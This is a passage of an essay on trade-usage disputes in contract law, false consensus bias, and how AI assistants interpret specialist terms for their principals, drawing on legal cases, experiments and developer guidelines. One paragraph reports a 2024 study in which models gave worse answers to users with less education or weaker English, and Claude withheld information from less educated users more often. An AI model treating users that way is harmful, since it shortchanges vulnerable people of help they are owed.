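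In the first dispute, workers at a company that sold sand for sandblasting fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and participants were asked whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the second, blasting for a new ski lodge damaged a house a quarter of a mile away, and participants were asked whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. They then estimated how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. For half of the participants, a "yes" meant the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant the insurer did not. This made no significant difference, so sympathy for one side probably does not explain the answers.

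Solan and colleagues gave the same disputes to 64 state and federal judges at a conference, using only the version in which "yes" meant no cover. The table shows the percentage who chose each answer and, in brackets, their average estimate of how many other judges would agree with them.

| Group and term | Yes | No | Can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, "pollution" | 45.0 (60.5) | 41.7 (63.4) | 13.3 (38.4) |
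| Laypeople, "earth movement" | 40.0 (67.4) | 40.0 (63.1) | 20.0 (36.5) |
| Judges, "pollution" | 12.1 (69.5) | 60.6 (68.8) | 27.3 (77.2) |
| Judges, "earth movement" | 22.6 (71.0) | 71.0 (72.5) | 6.5 (79.0) |

Laypeople on both sides believed they were in the majority, but neither side had one. On average they overestimated agreement by 19 percentage points for "pollution" and 23.5 for "earth movement". Of the 60 people who read about the sand, 54 were at least moderately confident in their answer.

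The judges agreed with each other more than the laypeople did, but nearly all of them, whichever answer they had given, expected about 70 or 80 per cent of judges to agree with them. Their estimates were therefore roughly right if they were in the majority and badly wrong if they were in the minority. The average error for "pollution" was about 26 points, but more than half of that came from the nine judges who couldn't decide. Their mistake would do little harm in court, because a judge who can't decide what a term means is likely to call it ambiguous and look at more evidence. The errors of the four who said "yes" are more worrying, but four judges are too few to conclude much from.

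The judges also estimated how many laypeople would agree with them, which is the closest this study comes to an insider's guess about an outsider. Their estimates were too high by about 17 percentage points for "pollution" and 22 for "earth movement". Judges who answered "no" about the sand expected 69 per cent of judges and 50 per cent of laypeople to agree with them, but only about 42 per cent of laypeople did.

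Solan and colleagues chose these disputes because courts had already disagreed about similar ones. In a pilot with clear cases, 92 per cent of the answers were correct. People agree about typical examples of a category but disagree about borderline ones, such as whether a lamp is furniture. "Pollution" in this study has such borderline cases, whereas "chicken" in *Frigaliment* supposedly had a second, settled sense that poultry dealers knew. Dealers could agree almost perfectly about that sense and be wrong only about how many outsiders knew it.

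A study with many more terms found a smaller error. *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023) tested 25 insurance terms in 46 scenarios with 1,380 Americans recruited online. Each scenario had one version that the researchers thought the policy clearly covered, one that it clearly did not, and one that was open to dispute. In one disputed version, a policy covers damage "from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and a strong wind drives waves from a lake into a house. Participants overestimated agreement in the disputed versions by about 15 points on average.

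The size of the error varied widely between scenarios, and people sometimes underestimated agreement when it was high. The researchers also misjudged some of their own material. In the versions they had written as clearly not covered, only 72 per cent of the answers were "no". They acknowledge that this probably showed their own false consensus bias, but they also suspect that some participants wanted the policyholder to win.

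### What this means for an insider who relied on a usage

An insider's reliance on a usage counts only if it was reasonable, and these results show that his sincerity is poor evidence that it was. A dealer can honestly believe that everyone reads a word his way when fewer than half do, and another dealer can be just as honest and confident about the opposite reading.

The same problem affects proof that the usage exists. Bernstein found that the only evidence of a usage often comes from the parties or their employees. Even an employee with no wish to help his employer may overstate how many people share his understanding of a word. His old orders and invoices are better evidence because they show how he used the word and don't depend on his estimate of what others mean by it.

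An insider could reply that dealers talk to each other every day, so they know their colleagues' vocabulary much better than strangers in a park know each other's views on pollution. That is plausible for a small market like asphalt paving in Hawaii, but less so for the New York textile merchants who could not agree on "first quality". This reply also doesn't help an insider who claims to have known what an outsider would understand, because talking to colleagues mostly teaches him what colleagues think.

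The experiments with names weaken the insider's position if the two sides had talked. People can pick up signs that a listener lacks the vocabulary and adjust within a few exchanges, so it is reasonable to expect an insider to notice them. If he received only a signed form, there may have been no such signs.

Outsiders have the same bias. False consensus therefore helps to explain why neither side asks, but it doesn't make either side's claim stronger.

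Advising people to be more careful may not help much. Solan and colleagues describe an experiment by Krueger and Clement in which students who had been told about false consensus bias still showed it to much the same degree. A better remedy would work even when nobody suspects a problem. Solan and colleagues want insurers that use "pollution" in an unusually broad sense to say so prominently, perhaps with examples, since insurers have seen the same disputes many times and most policyholders have never thought about them. A mill that often sells to furniture makers could likewise state prominently what it means by "50 mm".

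### Whether language models ask or guess

A language model that receives an instruction is in the listener's position. It can ask its principal what a word means, guess, or write a long answer that covers several possible meanings.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied how language models handle grounding in practice. Grounding is the process by which people in a conversation establish that they understand each other. The researchers compared two sets of logs of people using OpenAI's models, WildChat and Bing Chat, with MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the purpose of each turn, and its labels matched their own reasonably well on a sample.

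| Share of turns | Conversations with models | Conversations with human assistants |
|---|---|---|
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasize that the models clarified only a third as often as human users did. The human assistants clarified no more often than the models, so the gap may have as much to do with the assistant's role as with the technology.

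The corrections are better evidence of a problem. Users corrected the models six times as often as they corrected the human assistants, which suggests that the human assistants needed fewer questions because they guessed better. The comparison is still rough, because people brought different tasks to the models and the human assistants. Misunderstandings also tended to continue in WildChat, where the chance that a user's turn dealt with one was 12 per cent at the start and 30 per cent after one such turn.

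An assistant that guesses and waits for corrections can work well when users can easily see its mistakes, as when a programmer who wanted JavaScript gets Python. But a person who uses a word in its specialist sense may not notice that the answer relies on the ordinary sense. Logs of corrections will therefore omit many of the misunderstandings that resemble trade usage disputes.

Shaikh and colleagues also built a test, RIFTS, from about 1,800 real requests. It requires a model to be selective about when to ask questions, and most of the leading models of early 2025 did badly on it. Those models are now well out of date, so the result is useful only as a baseline for later ones.

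Coding tasks make it easier to measure whether asking helps, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removes information from the instructions for software repair tasks and tests three abilities separately: detecting that something is missing, asking a useful question, and using the answer. The models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. When they interacted with the user on an incomplete task, they obtained important information and performed up to 74 per cent better.

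That figure is a relative improvement and the best case. A model that solved 20 tasks in 100 without asking would solve about 35 by asking. Even so, the main weakness was failing to notice that there was something to ask about, a mistake people also make with contract terms. The tasks could omit any kind of information, such as a detail of a software fault, so the result concerns ambiguity in general. A model that notices when a fault report lacks a detail might still miss the second meaning of a familiar word, because the instruction looks complete.

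*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect success on software tasks and uses the results to train a model to ask questions. This is better than training a model to ask questions that merely sound helpful. The same approach would suit trade terms, where one question about "50 mm" may help more than 20 about the rest of the order.

### When a company has its own definition

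Questions about a company's database come closer to a trade usage. Suppose a manager asks how many active customers the company has. In that company, "active" means having bought something in the past 90 days, and 12,000 customers have. A model that counts every open account might answer 40,000. Both readings of "active" are sensible, and the manager couldn't tell from the number alone that the model had used a different one.

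*BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) tests models on ambiguous questions of this general kind. The model has to turn an English request into a query in SQL, the language most databases use, and it can get more information from a simulated user and from the database environment. The benchmark contains several sorts of deliberate ambiguity. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, distinguishes vague intentions, technical choices about how to write the query, and gaps in the model's knowledge of the field, which are the closest of the three to an unknown trade usage.

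The analogy is incomplete, partly because a definition used inside one company is narrower than a usage that a whole trade observes. More importantly, a model succeeds by finding each question's intended query, so it could do well on the definitions by always adopting the company's. It never has to decide whether the person asking knows that definition. An outside auditor or an employee in her first week might mean "active" in the ordinary sense. In the terms of the restaurant lease, the benchmark tests whether a model can learn what "fuel" means to restaurant owners, but not whether it can tell if the speaker is the tenant or the landlord.

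*Beyond Correctness* also gives a reason not to expect too much from asking for clarification. To study ambiguity separately from ordinary mistakes in writing SQL, it supplied a clarification for every important ambiguity in each question and kept only the questions for which the resulting query then gave the right result. That left 171 of the 300 questions in the smaller set (57 per cent) and 225 of the 600 in the larger one (37.5 per cent).

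Even with all those clarifications, the model failed on 43 per cent of the smaller set and 62.5 per cent of the larger one. The failures may have had several causes, including simple errors in the SQL. Removing the failed questions makes sense for the researchers' purpose, but success rates on the remaining questions will overstate how often a clarifying question leads to a correct answer on the full benchmark.

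### Guessing how others read a term, and who the user is

A model could also help a drafter by predicting how many readers will understand a term in a given way. Waldon and colleagues tried this with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. They asked it what percentage of English speakers would think that the policy covered each of their 138 insurance claims. Nearly all of its predictions were 80 or 90 per cent, and they accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

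With nine worked examples from the experiment, the figure rose to 33 per cent, but some errors remained large. In one scenario, a man's insurance policy covered damage caused by a storm. Lightning cut off his power, and he dropped a candle in the attic and burned most of his roof. The model most often predicted that 90 per cent of people would think the policy covered the fire, but only 3 per cent did. The improvement is a more lasting result than these errors, and it suggests that records of how people actually read a trade's terms could help a model predict misunderstandings, just as they would help a judge.

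Predicting how one particular person uses a word is a different task, and models may do it less well for some people than for others. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) compared the answers models gave to different kinds of users. All the models it tested did worse for people with less formal education, weaker English or both, and the drop was largest for people with both. Among users from outside the United States, more education made the difference much smaller. Claude, Anthropic's model, also withheld information from less educated users more often.

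These results are for models from 2024, and they measure the quality of the answers, not how accurately a model judged what a user knew. They still matter for trade terms because the signs that might reveal a person's expertise overlap with signs of schooling and native language. A model that treats clumsy English as a lack of expertise could give an experienced foreign dealer a worse answer in general, and could also give him the ordinary meaning of a word he was using in its trade sense.

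A model could also make the opposite mistake and assume that a user has trade knowledge they lack. Frigaliment used the English word "chicken" in its German cables, but that did not by itself show that the buyer knew how American poultry dealers used the word. Fluent English would not have shown it either.

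## How an AI should decide which sense its principal means

An AI assistant can usually define a word in both its ordinary and its specialist sense, but it has to work out whether its principal knows both. In most of the court cases, by contrast, the problem was that someone did not know the trade usage.

Suppose a hospital manager gives an assistant a table showing how waiting times changed at 40 clinics, and asks it to delete every clinic where the change was not significant. To a statistician, a change is significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. In ordinary English, it is significant if it is big enough to matter. A fall of one minute at a clinic with 40,000 patients may be statistically significant but trivial, while a fall of thirty minutes among twelve patients may matter without being statistically significant. If the assistant picks the wrong sense, it will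 delete clinics the manager wanted to see, and nothing in the finished table will show the mistake.

### Sharing a convention, not knowing it, and deferring to it

The manager may use "significant" as statisticians do, because she is one or has worked with them. She may use it in the ordinary sense, perhaps without having heard of any other. Or she may only vaguely know what the word means here but intend whatever statisticians mean by it. A trainee whose supervisor told him to "take out the non-significant ones" could easily be in this position.

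Philosophers call this semantic deference. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. Yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because other people could tell the trees apart and he used the word as a member of their community. He called this the division of linguistic labor. People who buy and sell gold without being able to test it still mean gold by the word, not any yellow metal that would fool them.

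Tyler Burge extended the idea in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. The man tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the man accepts this and asks what is wrong with his thigh. Burge argued that the man had a false belief about arthritis all along, not a true belief about some broader ailment he had made up. If he had grown up in a community that also used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh, the same words would have expressed a different, true belief.

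Some philosophers disagree. Tim Crane (1991) argued that the man has a concept that covers thighs as well as joints and is wrong only about which word expresses it. The man wants treatment, and an assistant can help him get it without settling this dispute. If he asks it to book an appointment at an arthritis clinic for his thigh, it should tell him what "arthritis" means and help him find someone to examine the thigh.

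His reaction to the doctor does suggest that a useful test is whether the speaker would accept a correction. A person who defers will say "oh, then that's what I meant." The poultry seller in *Frigaliment* would not have said that if a dealer had told him that a stewing hen was not a chicken.

Outsiders don't defer to the trade on the meaning of many trade terms, so an assistant can't assume that everyone who uses a word with a specialist meaning is deferring to the specialists. People know that there are experts on elms and arthritis, but they don't think of bricklayers as experts on the word "thousand." A householder who learns that a "thousand" bricks can mean fewer than a thousand will probably feel cheated rather than corrected. Deference is most likely when the phrase is obviously technical, as "wall count, solid measure" was, or when the speaker is passing on somebody else's instruction.

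A deferring user and an insider will usually want the same result, but the deferring user may also need an explanation. The trainee, for example, wants the statisticians' test but may not realize that it will keep a clinic where waits fell by one minute.

### Evidence about the person

The simplest evidence is a stated role. If the manager says she is the hospital's statistician, the assistant can fairly take "significant" in the statistical sense. But a role doesn't show how long someone has been in a field, and many jobs overlap with several fields. If she says "I run the clinics", the assistant learns almost nothing about how much statistics she knows.

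Nearby terms are often better evidence of which sense someone means than the disputed word itself. Someone who refers correctly to a "95 per cent confidence interval" probably knows the statistical sense of "significant," since few outsiders use the phrase. Incorrect use, such as a request for "the confidence interval of each patient," suggests that she has picked up the vocabulary without the meaning, which points to deference.

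The document she is editing may also show which sense she means. If the table has a column of p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce each result, "not significant" probably refers to that column. But an analyst may have sent her the table, and she may never have looked at the column. A footnote she wrote herself defining "significant" would be much better evidence.

Earlier corrections are among the most direct evidence of what she means. Perhaps she complained last week that a one-minute fall was "not significant to anyone in the waiting room." But the assistant may no longer have that remark. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ChatGPT shortens overly long conversations, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. She would reasonably assume that her correction still applied.

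Her purpose can show which sense she means when her vocabulary doesn't. If she wants the board to see where patients now wait much less, she needs the clinics with large changes. If she is preparing the table for a medical journal, she probably needs the statistical test.

Sometimes a price or quantity favors one reading. A price of 33 cents a pound, for example, fitted stewing hens better than broilers. Similarly, the manager might mention that she expects about seven clinics to remain. If 31 clinics pass the statistical test and seven had falls of more than ten minutes, she almost certainly means large changes. This works only if she has some idea of the figures. If she guessed the number, it is no better as evidence of her meaning than the Swiss buyer's price would have been if he knew nothing of the New York market.

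These pieces of evidence can come from the same source. If she pasted in an email from an analyst, the technical terms, the p-values and the mention of a journal may all be the analyst's. An assistant that treats them as separate signs of her expertise will become far too confident in it.

### The cost of guessing and the cost of asking

A calculation shows how the evidence should affect what the assistant does. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who send such requests are insiders, who mean the statistical sense, and the rest mean the ordinary one. Half of the insiders mention confidence intervals correctly at some point, but only a tenth of the others do. The manager has mentioned them. The chance that she is an insider is now

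$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.88$$

If the assistant uses the statistical sense, it has just under a 12 per cent chance of being wrong. It can go ahead silently, go ahead and state its assumption, or ask first. Say that a question costs $1 of her time and always gets a correct answer. Reading a stated assumption costs her 10 cents. If the assumption is wrong, she notices four times out of five and it costs $2 to redo the work. Otherwise she bears the full cost of the mistake, $L$. With $p$ as the chance of a wrong reading, the expected costs are

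$$\text{silent: } pL \qquad \text{stated: } 0.10 + p(0.8 \times 2 + 0.2L) \qquad \text{ask: } 1$$

| Task | Cost of an uncorrected mistake | Go ahead silently | State the assumption | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting rows in her own copy | $2 | $0.24 | $0.34 | $1.00 |
| Drafting a summary for a meeting | $20 | $2.35 | $0.76 | $1.00 |
| Sending the table to every clinic | $500 | $58.82 | $12.05 | $1.00 |

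On these numbers, the assistant should go ahead silently if a mistake would cost less than about $3, state its assumption if it would cost between $3 and $30, and ask if it would cost more. Without the remark about confidence intervals, the chance of error would be 40 per cent, and the assistant should ask if a mistake would cost more than $3.25. That one remark therefore raises the threshold for asking about ninefold.

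In the last row, the figure for stating the assumption is too generous. She will read the assumption after the table has gone to the clinics, when she can't unsend it. Stating an assumption helps only if the person sees it while the work is still easy to change.

The less likely reading is sometimes the better one to act on. Suppose that wrongly using the statistical sense would cost $50, because it would remove the clinics she most wanted to show, while wrongly using the ordinary sense would cost $2. The expected cost is then $5.88 for the statistical sense and $1.76 for the ordinary one, even though she is 88 per cent likely to mean the statistical sense. Often the assistant can avoid the choice by hiding the rows instead of deleting them, or by adding a column for each sense and letting her sort the table.

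Asking a question also doesn't always get a correct answer. Someone who doesn't know the difference may say yes to "Do you mean statistically significant?" because it sounds rigorous. It would be better to ask about a result, for example whether she wants to keep a clinic where the wait fell by one minute but the change was probably not due to chance. She can answer that without knowing statistics.

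None of this helps if the assistant doesn't notice that the word has two senses, which was the main weakness in the experiments on underspecified software tasks. The burden of answering questions also grows quickly in long tasks. A principal who is interrupted 30 times to confirm familiar words will soon approve everything without reading it.

### What developers tell their models

Two leading developers publish detailed instructions on how their models should read a request. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Anthropic's model Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, reading a request "neither too literally nor too liberally." For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for a smoother essay probably doesn't want new arguments.

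Anthropic's guidelines also ask Claude to respect "background desiderata," the standards a person expects an answer to meet but might not mention even if asked about their goals. Their example is a programmer who wants to keep using the same programming language. A trade usage is much like this for an insider, who would never think to mention that mills measure planks before drying. But the furniture maker, an outsider, would also never think to mention that a 50 mm plank should actually measure 50 mm. Background desiderata explain why neither person specifies the measurement, but the assistant still has to find out which of them it is dealing with.

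OpenAI revised the rules for its models on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the models need to understand human intentions well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to those intentions. A new subsection called "consider context carefully" deals with conversations, memories and other evidence of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revised rules also treat following relevant professional norms as part of acting with care. That is sensible for a statistician's assistant, but when a manager asks for help with statistics, it is less obvious whether the relevant norms are those of managers or statisticians.

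According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should cover every likely meaning of an ambiguous request if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. It should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of the request. So if the manager used "significant" loosely last week, that is evidence about what the word means for today's table, but it shouldn't outweigh a plain request today for a test at the 5 per cent level.

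OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." An assistant may believe, perhaps rightly, that the manager would prefer the statistical sense if someone explained it to her. But she hasn't chosen that sense yet, so the assistant should explain the difference and let her decide.

The 2025 version was more explicit about when to guess. If the user's intent was unclear, the model was to give a robust answer or a safe guess where it could, stating assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. When acting on a user's behalf, it was to minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. This rule is close to the calculation above, and it rightly gives less weight to mistakes the user can undo. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar in practice, though OpenAI now lets users override its rule on controlling side effects.

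He also complains that in many of the new examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The same is true of Anthropic's examples. Nobody needs much guidance to see that a Python programmer wants Python code. An example with "significant" or "50 mm" would be more useful, because a competent reader could misread it.

Besides the user, both companies also recognize as a principal the business that builds a product on the model, which OpenAI calls the developer and Anthropic calls the operator. In 2025 OpenAI gave the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and noted that users may not know those instructions exist. Suppose a clinic's instructions define "urgent" as needing attention within 24 hours, and a patient types that she has an urgent problem. The definition should govern how the assistant files her message,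 but it is not evidence of what she meant, and she may need an ambulance.

### How much a model can infer from the rest

People rarely write out all their background standards, so an assistant has to infer them. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested a similar skill with contracts. They took real contracts, hid a negotiated term, described an event that the term would cover, and asked readers to predict what the term provided. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time. Language models were right 88 per cent of the time.

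This is a good answer to one criticism of Arbel and Hoffman's earlier paper, *Generative Interpretation*. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein had objected that no experiment can show whether a model interprets a contract correctly, because nobody has access to the true legal meaning. With a hidden term, the correct answer is at least what the parties signed. Jonathan Choi objected that a model's legal judgments change with the wording of the prompt, which testing can partly address. Arbel and Hoffman found that differently trained models gave the same answers under various prompts.

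But the 88 per cent may not hold for outsiders. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and only a third from the particular contract. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 per cent of the time when it was unusual. An assistant that relies on the same expectations will do best for people who want what is normal in the field. The furniture maker who expects dry planks is an unusual customer for a mill, so he is the kind of person the assistant is most likely to misread.

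The test also treats the signed text as correct. That text shows what its drafters, who were probably familiar with the field, chose, but not whether a newcomer who signed the contract understood it the same way.

### What carries over from the law

Section 201 of the Restatement favors a party who had no reason to know of a different meaning over one who did. If an assistant and the manager were parties to a contract, her meaning would usually prevail, because the assistant can define both senses of "significant" and she may know only one. The rule therefore supports using the principal's meaning.

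The conclusion is right, but partly for different reasons. Judges apply section 201 after something has gone wrong, when each party wants the other to bear the loss. An assistant has not shipped goods or budgeted for work in reliance on its own understanding, so it has no interest to weigh against the principal's meaning. It can also ask the principal before it acts, which a judge ruling years later cannot do for the parties.

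American sales law binds a new dealer to his trade's usages partly to protect the people who deal with him, but an assistant needs no such protection from its principal. If a new analyst plainly uses "significant" to mean "large," the assistant should act on that meaning and mention the other sense, even if his colleagues think he ought to have known it. The assistant also shouldn't count carelessness against him, because fault helps a judge decide who pays but is little help in working out what someone wants done.

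Contract law also gives little weight to private meanings. An assistant should give them more weight when it has evidence of them. Still, the law's approach has merit, because people need to predict what an assistant will do with a clear instruction, and they can't if it keeps looking for a hidden meaning. Other people may also rely on the instruction. If the manager's request goes into a record that auditors will read, its ordinary meaning matters to them whatever she had in mind.

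The transfer works better when the assistant's principals have opposed interests. For example, a customer might ask the assistant on an insurer's website whether a policy covers "pollution." The insurer supplied the word, has seen disputes about it and gains if the customer misunderstands it. Learned Hand's reasoning in *Gaunt* applies almost unchanged, so the assistant should explain the insurer's sense before the customer relies on the ordinary one.

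Several scholars start from agency law instead, which is a closer fit because an agent already works for the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that a principal's instructions seldom cover everything, so the law gives an agent implied authority to act as it "reasonably understands" the task to require. In one of its examples, an agent chooses UPS because the mail has recently been unreliable, and the price is within the principal's limit. The choice would probably be authorized even though nobody had mentioned UPS.

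This test resembles the rule that let the tallow brokers follow market usages only on details. It also takes into account what the agent knows, which helps with specialist words. A human assistant who knew the manager had never studied statistics could not reasonably understand her to mean a statistical test.

Still, implied authority mainly determines who is liable. A human agent who guesses reasonably is protected even if the guess is wrong. An AI agent has no money and needs no protection, and a wrong guess would still leave the manager with the wrong table. So although a reasonable guess is enough for agency law, a good assistant should ask if asking is easy and a mistake would be serious.

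*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents, which studies how one person relies on another who knows more. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) considers how the law can inform value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. A review of this work, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), reports that several scholars think agency law would need changes first. According to the review, Kolt says that it is hard to determine what an AI agent knows or ought to know, and that the scope of its authority can be unclear.

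Some lawyers reject the comparison between AI systems and legal agents because a system without legal personality can't consent to act for anyone. Others point out that developers and hosting companies also control these systems, so it is uncertain who the principal is. These are serious objections to making an AI system a legal agent, but they matter less if agency law only supplies advice about reading instructions, since a system doesn't need legal personality to follow advice. They apply fully once the assistant deals with a third party.

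### Ordering from a trade for a newcomer

Suppose a new timber merchant tells an AI purchasing agent to order £90,000 worth of "planks 50 mm thick" from a mill that measures planks before drying them. He expects the planks to be 50 mm thick when dry. If the agent copies his words into the order, the mill will send planks that have shrunk to 46 mm.

The phrase means one thing in his message to the agent and another in the agent's message to the mill, so the agent has to put his meaning into the mill's terms. To end up with 50 mm after 8 per cent shrinkage, he needs planks that measure about 54 mm when wet. At the same price by volume, these would cost about £97,800. He hasn't approved the additional £7,800, so the agent should check with him before ordering.

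Checking might also show that he wants the thinner planks. If he plans to resell them to builders who use the trade's measure, they will expect "50 mm" to mean 46 mm of dry wood, and thicker planks would only cost him money. The builders may also hold him to that usage even though he doesn't know it. If the AI briefly explains the usage instead of just translating his words, he can decide which planks to order.

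Unlike the assistant in the earlier cases, the mill has a reliance interest. It priced and cut the planks in the usual way after receiving an ordinary order from a timber merchant. It never saw what the merchant told his AI agent in private. Under the UCC's membership rule, the merchant would probably be bound even if he had ordered the planks himself.

Using an AI agent could make his position worse. A newcomer who writes his own emails may ask odd questions or misuse a term, which might give the mill reason to know that he misunderstands. An AI agent will write a fluent order in the trade's vocabulary, removing the signs of inexperience that could have led the mill to explain the usage or persuaded a judge that it should have. The agent can prevent the misunderstanding by writing "50 mm after drying," which the mill can't misread and a reader outside the trade can follow.

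He also can't count on getting out of the contract by showing that the agent misunderstood him. As *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) summarizes the law for human agents, an agreement binds the principal if the agent had authority to make it or if the other party reasonably perceived such authority. If judges treat AI agents the same way, a mill that received a normal order from the merchant's usual purchasing system would have a strong case.

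### Whether the AI's knowledge counts as the buyer's

An outsider such as the furniture maker has more to lose, because he may have a real defence of ignorance. He might lose that defence if the AI agent that placed his order could have explained exactly how mills measure planks. A potato-growing company could not plead ignorance of a usage that its newly hired expert knew, because the law imputed the expert's knowledge to the company.

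DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, explains that imputation, which treats a principal as knowing what an agent knows, determines the principal's rights against third parties the agent deals with on the principal's behalf. The rule assumes that the agent has agreed to act for the principal. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of this field, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. On that view, the law could not impute an AI's knowledge to the furniture maker, just as it would not impute the contents of a dictionary on his desk.

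The leading decision on what a trading program's owner knows is Singapore's *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to automatic trades at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed them and argued that the trader who gained from them should be taken to have known of the mistake. Most of the judges looked at what the trader's programmer had known, because the program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input.

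That approach is hard to apply to a language model. The same instruction can produce different orders on different days, and the people who trained the model were not thinking about planks. Judges might look instead to the person who gave the instruction, but he was a furniture maker who had never heard of the usage. Either way, *Quoine* gives the mill little support for imputing everything in the model to him.

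The mill could hold the furniture maker to the trade usage in other ways. If he read a warning from the agent that mills measure wet planks, he had actual knowledge. If his company has a purchasing department and the warning went unread in its system, the UCC's rule on reasonable routines for passing on information might have the same effect.

One argument for going further is that a furniture maker who uses AI instead of paying a timber buyer gets some of the benefit that the potato grower got from its expert.

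But the potato grower hired one man for his knowledge of one trade. A general-purpose model can describe the usages of thousands of trades, with varying accuracy. If the law imputed all of this knowledge to anyone who used the model, every customer with an AI agent would count as an insider in all those trades, and the outsider's defence would almost disappear. It would be better to impute only the knowledge that the agent gave the user or relied on in that transaction. A company could not then plead ignorance of a usage its own agent had exploited, but it would not be treated as knowing every fact the model could have produced if asked.

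Broad imputation would not reliably help the mills either. A mill may also use a language model, and that model can describe how furniture makers read "50 mm." If each side has reason to know the other's meaning, neither meaning prevails under section 201, and there may be no contract.

### Whether everyone now has reason to know

Even a buyer who places the order himself could have asked a chatbot what "50 mm" means to a mill. The law has not settled whether this changes what he has reason to know. Access to AI alone should make no difference, because reason to know depends on the information he already has. "Should know" is easier to extend to this buyer, because it can include a duty to find out. The reasoning in *Tidal Energy* is also easier to extend, because it concerns what a customer could discover by asking.

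Under O'Gorman's cost test, a $10 telephone call that could protect $700 was worth making once the chance of a specialist meaning passed 1.4 per cent. If a chatbot can check the contract for 50 cents, the threshold falls to about 0.07 per cent. The chatbot can also check every word at once, which weakens the objection that an outsider doesn't know which word to ask about.

The check may cost more than 50 cents, though. If the chatbot lists 20 phrases that might have special meanings and the buyer makes a $10 call about each, the total is $200.50, which is worth spending only if there is at least a 29 per cent chance that one of them matters. The chatbot may also miss usages that nobody has written down, such as the Rochester builders' practice of including the exteriors in a painting job. An outsider who got a reassuring answer would then have less reason to suspect a usage than one who never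 asked.

Courts should also expect more of insiders when AI is cheap. A mill can ask a chatbot how a furniture maker would read its order form. It needs to do this only once for each form, while every new customer would have to check the form separately. So if judges decide that outsiders should have asked an AI system about the mill's words, they should also ask why the mill did not ask one how its customers would understand them.
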